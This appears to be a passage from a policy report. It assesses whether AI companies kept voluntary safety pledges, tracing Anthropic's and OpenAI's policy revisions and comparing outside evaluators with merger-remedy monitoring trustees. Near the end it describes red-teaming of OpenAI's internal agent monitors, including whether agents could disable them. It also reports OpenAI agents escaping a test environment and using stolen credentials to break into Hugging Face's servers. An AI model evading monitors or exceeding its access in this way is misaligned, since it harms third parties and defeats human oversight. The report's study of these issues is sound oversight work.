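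The formula is much less of a problem for the commitment on public reporting, because companies promised to publish information. The average score across seven indicators was 64%, which is about as close as the study comes to a true rate of compliance. Companies were most reliable at doing what they would have wanted to do anyway. All sixteen described what their flagship models could do, which also helps to advertise them, but only five published evaluations of severe risks, such as help with biological weapons.

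The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than fifteen months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments. The first group also contained most of the large developers, which have more staff to write up such evidence. Either explanation could account for the gap even if the pledge changed no company's behaviour.

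Eight companies had published accounts of how they were meeting the commitments, and Wang and colleagues sometimes disagreed with them. Meta counted its public documentation as information sharing, but the researchers gave points only for sharing information that was not already public. Salesforce cited its reward programme for reporting security flaws but did not specify that it covered the company's AI systems. The researchers were more impressed by a page where Anthropic lists each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken, though they did not treat the page as proof that Anthropic had kept them.

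### Who published a framework

Whether a company has published a frontier safety framework is much easier to check. The signatories of the Seoul commitments had promised to publish one by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. In March, METR counted twelve developers with published frameworks. Ten were among the sixteen original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, whose document was still a draft. The other two, Magic and Nvidia, had joined the commitments only in February. Because METR counted a few weeks after the deadline, its total could include a framework that was slightly late.

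That left six original signatories without one. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM had summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had not published a framework, and neither had two later signatories, 01.AI and MiniMax. The total was still twelve of twenty in December 2025. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, reported that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework. The institute also urged Mistral to publish a full one.

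The companies promised more than publishing a framework. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories shortly after the deadline and found that ten had left at least one component unfulfilled. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives the breakdown: six companies fully met the commitments, four partly met them and six fell short. So 63% of the original signatories had published a framework by about the deadline, but only 38% had done everything they promised, at least in public. The Midas Project gave none of those six a grade above B−, because it found their risk thresholds vague and incomplete.

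### Scoring the frameworks

For *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and decides who is responsible. One researcher gave each criterion an initial score from 0% to 100%, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

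Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. These look dreadful, but the researchers deliberately chose a standard that no AI company was expected to meet yet. A fairer comparison may be with what other developers have already written down. A company that copied the best provision from any framework on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. (It is a coincidence that this matches the average in the White House study.)

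The gap was widest in governance, where a company that copied the best provisions would score 75%, while the median score was 20%. Most frameworks mentioned no executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Appointing an auditor requires no scientific breakthrough, so these scores are harder to excuse than the low scores for estimating unfamiliar risks. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it was willing to accept.

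SaferAI scored only the text of the frameworks. A company that writes that it "will" pause development scores higher than one that writes that it "may consider" pausing, even if the second company is more likely to pause. A company can also get a good score for stating a clear capability threshold that is far too high to catch a dangerous model. The researchers discuss both problems and publish their reasoning for all 780 scores, so others can challenge them. They also disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. Some of the scores are already out of date, because in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that they assessed.

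### Grading the companies

The latest broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to 3 June. The institute collected public documents and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades and kept individual ones confidential, so outsiders can't check how much the experts disagreed.

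| Company | White House pledges, to end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Framework score, 2025 (SaferAI) | Overall grade, 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | not graded |
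| xAI | did not sign | 16% | F |
| Z.ai | did not sign | no framework | D− |
| Mistral | did not sign | no framework | F |

Alibaba Cloud (D−) and DeepSeek (F), which the institute also graded, signed neither set of pledges. The three assessments rank the companies in a similar order, which is some evidence that the scores are not arbitrary. But all three draw heavily on company publications, so they may agree partly because they give the same companies credit for publishing a lot. Small changes of method can also affect the results. SaferAI placed Meta one point above Google DeepMind, whereas another tracker, AI Lab Watch, which also considered research and other conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

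The five companies that answered the institute's survey (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai) also took the top five places. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer questions about it, but answering also helped directly, because participation was an indicator and the answers gave the experts more evidence. Z.ai finished a hundredth of a grade point ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not reply, so Z.ai may well have placed fifth because it answered.

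Some of the other indicators have little to do with keeping promises. One is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company can reasonably refuse to sign that and still keep all its pledges. The institute also added indicators on military use and safety incidents in this edition, so a lower grade than in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) does not necessarily mean that a company's conduct got worse. The experts did object to one change in conduct, the weakening of earlier promises to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also focused on this change.

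One domain, current harms, comes closer to measuring results. It includes tests of how models respond to dangerous requests and whether they stay honest under pressure. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, neither of which had published a safety framework, received a C− there. Meta, whose framework earned a C−, received a D−. The domain also covers privacy, military work and past incidents, so the grades do not isolate model behaviour. Still, they give reason not to treat a better framework as evidence that a company's products are safer.

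Even the test results do not measure whether a pledge worked. A model might refuse dangerous requests because of a pledge, because business customers demand it, or because the developer would have trained it to refuse anyway. The institute calls benchmark performance a floor because the tests miss many harms that occur in ordinary use.

### Why 54% and 83% are different kinds of number

The companies' scores on the White House pledges, which average 54% and include an 83% for OpenAI, can't be compared directly with the 83% of merger remedies that FTC staff judged at least a qualified success. The FTC counted whole orders and asked whether competition had recovered, while Wang and colleagues counted passages of a pledge and asked whether the company had published evidence of keeping them. A company could score 90% by meeting every indicator except the three on weight security, even if anyone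 in the building could copy its most dangerous model.

The White House result changes with the unit counted. There are 128 combinations of company and commitment. On the study's scoring, with Palantir at zero for weight security, companies met every indicator in 23 of them (18%), and 14 of those 23 were for watermarking. If success means meeting all 30 indicators, the rate is zero. The same evidence supports a figure of 54%, 18% or 0%, depending on how much a company must do to count as a success.

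The European Commission's review of antitrust remedies is a better model because it rates implementation and effectiveness separately. The AI companies' scores only partly measure implementation and show almost nothing about effectiveness.

A real comparison would start with a list of individual promises, each with a due date and an agreed test of whether the company kept it. Reviewers would need evidence the company could not hand-pick, such as access logs for model weights, contracts with outside testers, and records showing whether safety tests finished before a model went into use. They would also need to know what each company was doing before it signed.

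Measuring whether the pledges work would require a separate test for each purpose. A hired team could test security by trying to steal the model weights. Reviewers could assess pre-release testing by tracking how often outsiders later found a dangerous capability that the developer's own tests had missed. Neither test would capture the rarest disasters, but both would show more directly than a document whether a pledge was achieving its purpose.

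AI companies' pledges are closer to the eight purely behavioural remedies rated in the European review, though all eight were legally binding. The FTC's 83% would be the wrong benchmark because most of the orders it covers were structural.

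## How individual AI pledges were kept, rewritten or broken

Scores taken on a single date cannot show what happened to a pledge once keeping it became burdensome. That requires following the pledge through its revisions, which is easiest with Anthropic. It published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By July 2026 it had issued nine versions, which it keeps online, most with the changes marked. Most of the well-documented episodes are therefore Anthropic's, but this does not mean that it broke more promises than its competitors, since a company that overwrites its old policy leaves much less for critics to find.

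### A late test and a longer deadline

The first version of Anthropic's policy required it to repeat its tests for dangerous capabilities every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished the latest round three days late. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as asking it to reason step by step. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the policy's safety margin, which was meant to give warning before a larger model became dangerous.

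Anthropic found these lapses in its own review and judged that they posed minimal risk. It then revised the rules, doubling the testing interval from three months to six on the grounds that the shorter cycle pushed staff to test often rather than well. It also dropped the numerical margin because nobody could yet predict it with confidence.

Dropping the margin is easy to defend because nobody knew how to meet that requirement. The longer interval between evaluations is harder to defend, because Anthropic had missed its deadline by three days and then gave itself three more months. Missing the deadline broke the promise and extending the interval weakened it, though neither probably made much difference to safety. Anthropic could change its own commitment, whereas Coloplast had no power to raise its price cap when it reported breaking it.

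### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework. It wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

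Critics, including Future of Life Institute president Max Tegmark, objected to the clause at once (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder noted that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that the revised framework "isn't much of a commitment", partly because of how it dealt with the level of assurance OpenAI needed.

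OpenAI did not break a promise by adding the clause, and Anthropic already had a similar one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, traces Anthropic's clause through the early versions of its policy. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 it added a footnote that widened the exception to cover any competitor that had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI's clause is narrower in one respect, because it applies only if the competitor has released its system.

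OpenAI's conditions look strict, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them. The condition about overall risk may also become easier to meet as more companies release poorly protected models, because each new company can argue that one more adds little to the danger. The requirement to stay more protective than the competitor is a real limit, but it ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to the conduct of the least careful developer. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards on these grounds, that would be erosion rather than evasion, because the company gave itself permission in advance.

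### Safeguards that arrived on time

Anthropic kept an important pledge in May 2025. Its policy required a stricter set of safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The company could not tell whether its models had reached that point. They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not prove that the risk was high. Although it could have used this doubt as a reason to wait, Anthropic activated the safeguards as a precaution (Anthropic, 2026).

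To comply, Anthropic had to tighten its security and develop classifiers, which are models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers for dangerous content. The company has since said that it did this "at reasonable costs". According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewriting of the policy, emphasised how much effort it took. Anthropic therefore kept a demanding pledge with no authority forcing it to. However, compliance never required it to abandon a finished model, so the case doesn't show what it would have done then.

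Anthropic also made the standard easier to meet just before activating it in May. On 14 May, it amended a footnote about which thieves its security had to stop. The old text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign government. The new text excluded all state-compromised insiders and sophisticated insiders of any kind.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change in its list of revisions. The weapons threat involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and they were more likely to get one by finding a way around its safeguards than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. The argument is sensible, but Anthropic had already revised the list of attackers in October 2024, and its published reasoning doesn't depend on facts it learned afterwards. Anthropic disclosed the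 change, but it still weakened the commitment, and the timing makes it look worse than the argument alone would.

A later lapse was probably more serious. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that the company had not noticed earlier, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic retroactively raised its rating of the weapons risk, though only to "low". The gap appears to have been unintentional, so "evasion" is too strong a word, but for most of a year the company was not fully doing what it had promised. Outsiders learned of it only because Anthropic told them. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who had expected little from these reports, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was wrong and that the company had revealed alarming things it did not have to disclose.

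### The end of the pause commitment

Anthropic's best-known promise was to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models. In the first version of its policy, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation. In a later version, quoted by Williams and Freund, it called the whole policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

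In early 2026 Anthropic's models were approaching one of the policy's thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case", a document identifying the main risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explaining how the company had reduced them. On 10 February Anthropic determined that the new Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult. It had foreseen the problem when it launched the previous model, and had promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every clearly more capable successor. It kept that promise by publishing the report for Opus 4.6, also on 10 February.

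Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the pause commitment. Anthropic's main explanation was that the danger depends on what all developers do. It argued that if one paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company had hoped that governments would act as models approached the thresholds, but they mostly had not. It also believed that no company could provide some of the later safeguards alone. For example, the research organisation RAND had described its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

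Critics objected loudly, but nobody could sanction Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Williams and Freund were less alarmed, partly because the escape clause had always made the commitment conditional and partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. But they observed that the company had let people believe the promise was binding.

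Anthropic's change was erosion under the definitions used for merger remedies. The company had always reserved the right to revise its policy, and it announced the change before any model had forced it to either pause or break its word. The difference between eroding a promise and breaking it may matter little to someone who had relied on it.

### Version 2.2 against version 3.0

Anthropic rewrote nearly every part of the policy, though news coverage focused on the pause. The table compares the May 2025 and February 2026 versions, using Williams and Freund's analysis and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

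| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards, subject to the escape clause | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors | Much looser |
| Current weapons safeguards (ASL-3) | Required, subject to the escape clause | Required whatever competitors do | Firmer |
| Security against theft by states | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended to the whole industry | Looser |
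| Model able to replace an entry-level researcher | Affirmative case required | No such threshold | Gone |
| Radiological and nuclear risks | Covered | Not covered | Gone |
| Sabotage by a highly trusted model | No separate category | Public account of capabilities and monitoring | New |
| Reports on overall risk | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Report every three to six months, covering some internal models | Firmer |
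| Outside review | Expert input on assessments | Public review, if a highly capable model's report is heavily redacted | Firmer, but narrow |
| Future safety work | Safeguards outlined two levels ahead | Safeguards for the next level, plus a public list of non-binding goals | Mixed |
| Better safeguards at a competitor | No duty to match them | Significant effort to match them at similar cost | New |

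Most of the duties that became firmer are duties to report, while most of those that became looser or disappeared are duties to protect something or to stop. The main exception is Anthropic's unconditional promise to maintain ASL-3, which it already had in place. More reporting is still valuable, because the gap in the classifiers might never have become public without the new Risk Reports.

Anthropic's two remaining duties to delay are narrower than they seem. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of a top research team. One applies if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

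Suppose three companies are about to reach this point at once, and two of them are careful and one is not. The first duty does not apply because Anthropic is not clearly ahead. The second does not apply either, because one careless competitor is enough to remove it. Nor does either duty apply if Anthropic lacks evidence about what its competitors are doing. This follows from Anthropic's argument that pausing alone is pointless, but it leaves the duties absent in the kind of race that most worries safety researchers.

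Later revisions strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April Anthropic clarified that it could pause whenever it saw fit, though this did not oblige it to. It then gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body within its corporate structure, the right to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it required itself to disclose every redaction in a public report. But it also stopped promising the unredacted version to all staff with regular clearance, and instead promised it to at least 200 employees.

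### What happened when the threshold arrived

Anthropic replaced its old research thresholds with one that would be met if AI had doubled the pace of AI progress. The policy gives the example of a year that would normally bring a ninefold gain. At double the pace, that year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In July 2026 the company narrowed the definition so that the threshold would not be met if AI was greatly speeding up research but other factors kept the overall pace constant.

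In August, Anthropic said it had not met the threshold but was less confident of this than before, according to SiliconANGLE. METR reviewed the unredacted analysis and calculated from Anthropic's figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR found it plausible that Anthropic had met the threshold by 15 July, a week after the narrower definition took effect, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

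On 10 November Anthropic changed its answer despite the narrower definition, saying in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing and reports finding no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

Before February, Anthropic defined the higher of its two research thresholds as a doubling of the pace. Under that policy, it would have had to strengthen its safeguards, pause or invoke the escape clause. Under the new policy, it plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical development, use AI to search them for threats, and test its models' alignment systematically. It must also obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model over the threshold. The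 company removed the stricter rule less than nine months before it would probably have applied.

On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had slowed down anyway, delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary. The company had also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). As an experiment, Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

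Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated that the delay would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued. Lifland thought this figure was slightly too low. Both could be right, since a delay can weaken one company's competitive position and still barely affect when dangerous models arrive. Lifland's figure also doesn't count the time gained for security and alignment work, which was the delay's main purpose, and outsiders cannot yet tell how well Anthropic used that time.

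### Erosion or learning?

Critics see a familiar pattern in these revisions, in which a company makes a strict promise while it is easy to keep and rewrites it once keeping it looks hard. Mowshowitz reported that many observers now expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not to do anything that would interfere much with its business plans.

Anthropic replies that nobody in 2023 knew how to write such a policy. It says preset thresholds turned out to be far more ambiguous than it had expected, and detailed lists of future safeguards were too rigid. Williams and Freund report that the company also argued that the old rules gave it a reason to deny danger, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger a pause. The November filing offers some support for this argument. Anthropic declared a threshold met based on a forecast, which it would have been much less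 likely to do if the declaration had required it to stop.

Both sides agree that competition influenced the change, but they disagree about whether that excuses it. In a statement that Firstpost reproduced, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Anthropic must have expected competitors, since the first version of its policy included an exception for reckless ones. It had more reason to be surprised that governments mostly did not follow its example with binding rules.

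The timing of a revision is the most obvious evidence of whether a company is trying to escape a rule. A company that revises a rule years before it could affect any model probably isn't. None of Anthropic's main relaxations came that early. It extended the testing interval after missing it, excluded more insiders in the month the security standard took effect, and dropped a research threshold two weeks after saying that the threshold was getting hard to rule out. This timing fits the critics' account better, but a company also learns most about a rule when it first has to apply it, so honest corrections would tend to come late as well.

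One way to judge a change to a pledge is to ask whether the company could have given the same reason earlier. Anthropic dropped the numerical testing margin because of what it learned from trying to measure it. Its reason for excluding more insiders would have been just as good seven months earlier. The pause falls in between, because competitors were an old problem but the failure of regulation was new.

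Anthropic tightened its rules on reporting and oversight but generally loosened the duties most likely to delay a product. If the early rules were simply inaccurate, corrections should have tightened them about as often as they loosened them. This pattern counts against the company's account but doesn't refute it, because people who wrote rules in 2023 expecting governments to help would have been wrong about many of them in the same direction.

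A company's conduct after it revises a pledge is harder to fake. The six-week delay to the training run counts against the prediction that Anthropic would do nothing to hurt its business, and Amodei says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has given up revenue or part of its lead many times. The company's public goals are a smaller test. It aimed to be at least as good by January 2027 at finding weaknesses in its own classifiers as the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this target in October 2026, but Anthropic graded the result itself. Only its own staff know whether the training run would have started on time without the safety work, which matters because Comcast, by Stoller's account, won credit for a concession it had already planned.

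The best evidence is inside the companies, where dated drafts would show who first proposed each change, whether safety or commercial staff asked for it, and which models were in training at the time. If Anthropic's researchers had objected to the insider rule in 2024, before any model was close to triggering it, the claim that the company changed the rule because of what it had learned would be much stronger. The critics would be right if the first objection came in May 2025 from people trying to meet a launch date.

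## Monitoring trustees and outside evaluators of AI companies

Competition authorities typically get evidence from inside a company by using a monitoring trustee, who answers to the authority. The trustee reads the company's records, questions its staff and reports on whether it is keeping its promises. AI companies have recently begun to let in outside evaluators who do similar work, but on whatever terms the company has agreed to.

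### How a trustee is appointed and supervised

In European merger cases, the firm proposes one or more candidates for monitoring trustee, often accountants or consultants. It has to show the European Commission that they are qualified and have no conflict of interest, and it submits the contract they would sign, including the fee. If the Commission rejects them, the firm proposes others, and if the Commission rejects those too, it names a trustee itself. The firm pays the trustee, but not in a way that could compromise the trustee's independence, such as a bonus for a clean report.

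The trustee then writes a work plan for the Commission to approve. The firm must give the trustee access to the records, staff, premises and technical information the job requires. The trustee reports regularly to the Commission and sends the firm a copy without other companies' secrets. The Commission can instruct the trustee at any time, but the firm cannot. If the trustee develops a conflict of interest or does the job badly, the Commission can make the firm replace it. The firm cannot dismiss the trustee on its own, and the old trustee normally stays until a new one has taken over.

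In Britain the firm also pays, but the trustee acts on behalf of the CMA and owes its duties to it. The arrangement depends on this rule. If a trustee finds that a merged firm's sales staff have been reading a competitor's confidential bids, it has to tell the CMA, even though the firm paying it would probably prefer to fix the problem quietly. In the United States, the FTC selects the monitor with the firm's consent, which the firm may not unreasonably withhold.

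These rules do not make a trustee fully independent. A consultancy that wants more of this work in Europe needs merging firms to propose it, and they may avoid one known for being difficult. The Commission can veto an unqualified candidate more easily than an overly agreeable one. However, the consultancy also needs the Commission to approve it next time, so it risks losing future work if it is caught hiding a breach.

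### Why Microsoft did not have to pay for its trustee

The European Commission learned in its case against Microsoft that a trustee's position can depend heavily on the firm's consent. In 2004 it ordered Microsoft to give competitors the technical information they needed to make their products work with Windows. It also required Microsoft to accept a trustee with access to its staff, documents and source code, and to pay the trustee's costs.

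Microsoft challenged this in court and won on that point in 2007. The General Court ruled that the Commission could not delegate its investigative powers to the trustee, a private person, or make Microsoft pay for the trustee's services, as members of the 2025 EU study team explained on Wolters Kluwer's competition law blog. The Commission could still hire experts to advise it.

Since that case, the Commission has not appointed a trustee under Article 7, where it imposes the remedy. It still uses trustees in Article 9 cases and mergers, because the firm in those cases offers to accept and pay for one as part of its commitments.

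The Microsoft case also shows why some trustees need technical skills. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Fixing the fix?*, the EU study team found that the documentation Microsoft supplied was incomplete and unusable, and that meaningful compliance took years of legal battles. Discovering that the documentation was unusable required a programmer, because an accountant could have confirmed only that Microsoft had delivered it. Someone checking the quality of an AI developer's safety tests would also need technical skills.

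A government that wanted evaluators inside AI companies would need either a law giving the evaluators access or something to offer in exchange for the companies' consent, as a competition authority can offer approval of a merger.

### Do trustees make remedies work?

American authorities almost always reserve the option of using a monitor. The FTC's 2017 study found this option in 97% of non-structural orders, a figure that presumably includes divestitures with conduct terms attached, since 97% of ten orders is not a whole number. Even so, some buyers of divested businesses hesitated to raise problems with FTC staff or the monitor. A buyer may depend on the seller for supplies or technical help in its first months and not want to annoy it, so a monitor who waits for complaints will miss some problems.

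The British evidence favours monitors who already know the industry, such as a regulator, as when Ofgem monitored Centrica's gas store, or another expert third party. The CMA also says that trustees, and managers who keep the businesses separate, help reduce the risks when firms complete a merger before the CMA has finished investigating it.

Müller's milk contract shows the limits of what a trustee can do. Müller carried out every recommendation its trustee made, but no trustee could have made Medina a strong competitor.

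The 2025 EU study provides the broadest figures. Trustees served in about half of the purely behavioural Article 9 cases, the vast majority of those with structural elements, and all of the structural ones. The remedies most likely to have a trustee also tended to be more effective, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the trustee.

A rough calculation shows how misleading this could be. Of the 51 Article 9 decisions in the study, 13 had structural remedies or structural elements and 38 were purely behavioural. Suppose that all 13 had a trustee, as did 19 of the 38, and that 80% of the 13 and 40% of the 38 succeeded, with or without a trustee. Then 18 of the 32 remedies with trustees would have succeeded, or 56%, compared with 40% of those without. Trustees would appear to raise the success rate by 16 percentage points even though they had no effect.

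Trustees could also look worse than they are, because the Commission may insist on one when it trusts the firm least, and because trustees find breaches that would otherwise stay hidden. To separate these effects, researchers would have to compare similar remedies with and without a trustee, and none of these reviews had enough cases to do that well.

The evidence is better on what authorities lose without a trustee. In one of the study's cases, the team could not verify how far the firm had complied, because there was no trustee and the main companies in the market refused to comment. The team recommended making trustees standard in both Article 7 and Article 9 cases, with the infringing firm paying for them in Article 7 cases. It also wanted sanctions for misleading compliance reports, which is sensible given how long Microsoft reported on its own compliance without catching that the browser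 choice was missing. One member of the team, Thomas Hoehn, works as a monitoring trustee and so has an interest in the main recommendation, though it is reasonable on other grounds.

### METR's three weeks inside OpenAI

One of the closest AI equivalents to a trustee's inspection took place at OpenAI. The company runs a system that monitors its internal AI agents for misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what their developers intended. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one employee from each of the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research tested that system to find out how much of the agents' activity it covered and whether agents could in principle disable or subvert it.

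*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) explains that METR's evaluators could examine OpenAI's internal code and documents, as well as the monitors' instructions and settings. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that they found gaps in coverage and several new vulnerabilities, and that OpenAI has since said it patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, though METR had not verified this when it published.

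With a trustee, an authority would have received the findings and could have set a deadline for repairs and had the trustee check them. Rein and Kaufman gave their 61-page internal report to OpenAI's researchers and security staff. The public account appeared on 22 October, ten weeks after the exercise ended. OpenAI may have fixed everything promptly, but outsiders have to rely on the company's own account of the repairs.

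A three-week review is also more like an inspection than continuous monitoring. If a safeguard fails for two weeks and a three-week review takes place at a random time in the same year, the chance that they overlap is only about 10% ((2 + 3) ÷ 52). An eleven-month failure, like the one Anthropic disclosed in its classifiers, would overlap with almost any such review. Short reviews are therefore good for finding lasting weaknesses, but they will probably miss brief lapses unless the company keeps logs that reviewers can search.

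METR (2026) had already reported in March on a similar exercise at Anthropic, in which one of its staff spent three weeks testing some of the company's monitoring and security systems. He found several new vulnerabilities, but none that severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers who score companies on their publications cannot compare a company's claims with its systems in this way.

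In October Anthropic gave METR "employee-level" access to its internal systems (Abdullahi, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, 2026). Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, but Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings from what they publish (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

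### The terms evaluators work under

OpenAI had made a similar promise in September 2026, when chief executive Sam Altman said independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". He made it after details came out about an attack that OpenAI had disclosed in July. A group of its agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

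On 16 November OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organisations that would work inside it (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published its terms in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares them with the terms of a trustee in a European merger.

| | Merger trustee | Transluce at OpenAI |
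|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Firm proposes, Commission approves or refuses | OpenAI approves each member of staff |
| Payment | Firm pays a fee the Commission has reviewed | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Access | Whatever the job requires | Agreed models and records; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Duration | Usually as long as the obligations need checking | Six weeks, with a more complete assessment intended in early 2027 |
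| Disputes | Commission decides | OpenAI executives, then a board committee |
| Publication | Reports are normally confidential | Public report, after OpenAI's redactions |
| Full report goes to | Commission | Board committee |

Payment is probably a less serious problem than the fact that no outside body can refuse or replace OpenAI's evaluators. Under the general terms in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and never makes payment depend on the results. In a merger, the firm also pays the trustee, but an authority can refuse or replace the trustee, which offsets the influence that payment gives the firm.

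An unpaid evaluator can still depend on the company for access. Transluce hopes to return in 2027 for a more complete assessment with broader access, which the company would have to grant. METR may be in a stronger position because it can use its experience at one developer when it negotiates with another.

The roles can also overlap. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A merger authority would probably reject a trustee that the merged firm had recently tried to buy. OpenAI has rules on cooling-off periods and disclosing conflicts of interest, but it applies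 them itself.

Evaluators are freer to publish than trustees, whose reports the public rarely sees. They need this freedom because publicity is the main pressure they can apply without an authority behind them. OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts required assessors to get written approval before publishing and treated even the terms of the agreement as confidential. The new arrangements are less restrictive. Transluce controls its report's conclusions and can tell readers if redactions affected them. It can also report which requests for access OpenAI refused.

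But Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those results may matter most, since the Hugging Face attack began during internal testing. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, and Transluce can take concerns to it directly. The committee may well be independent of the company's managers, but it is part of OpenAI's governance. Under a merger remedy, sending the trustee's report to the firm's own board would not satisfy the Commission.

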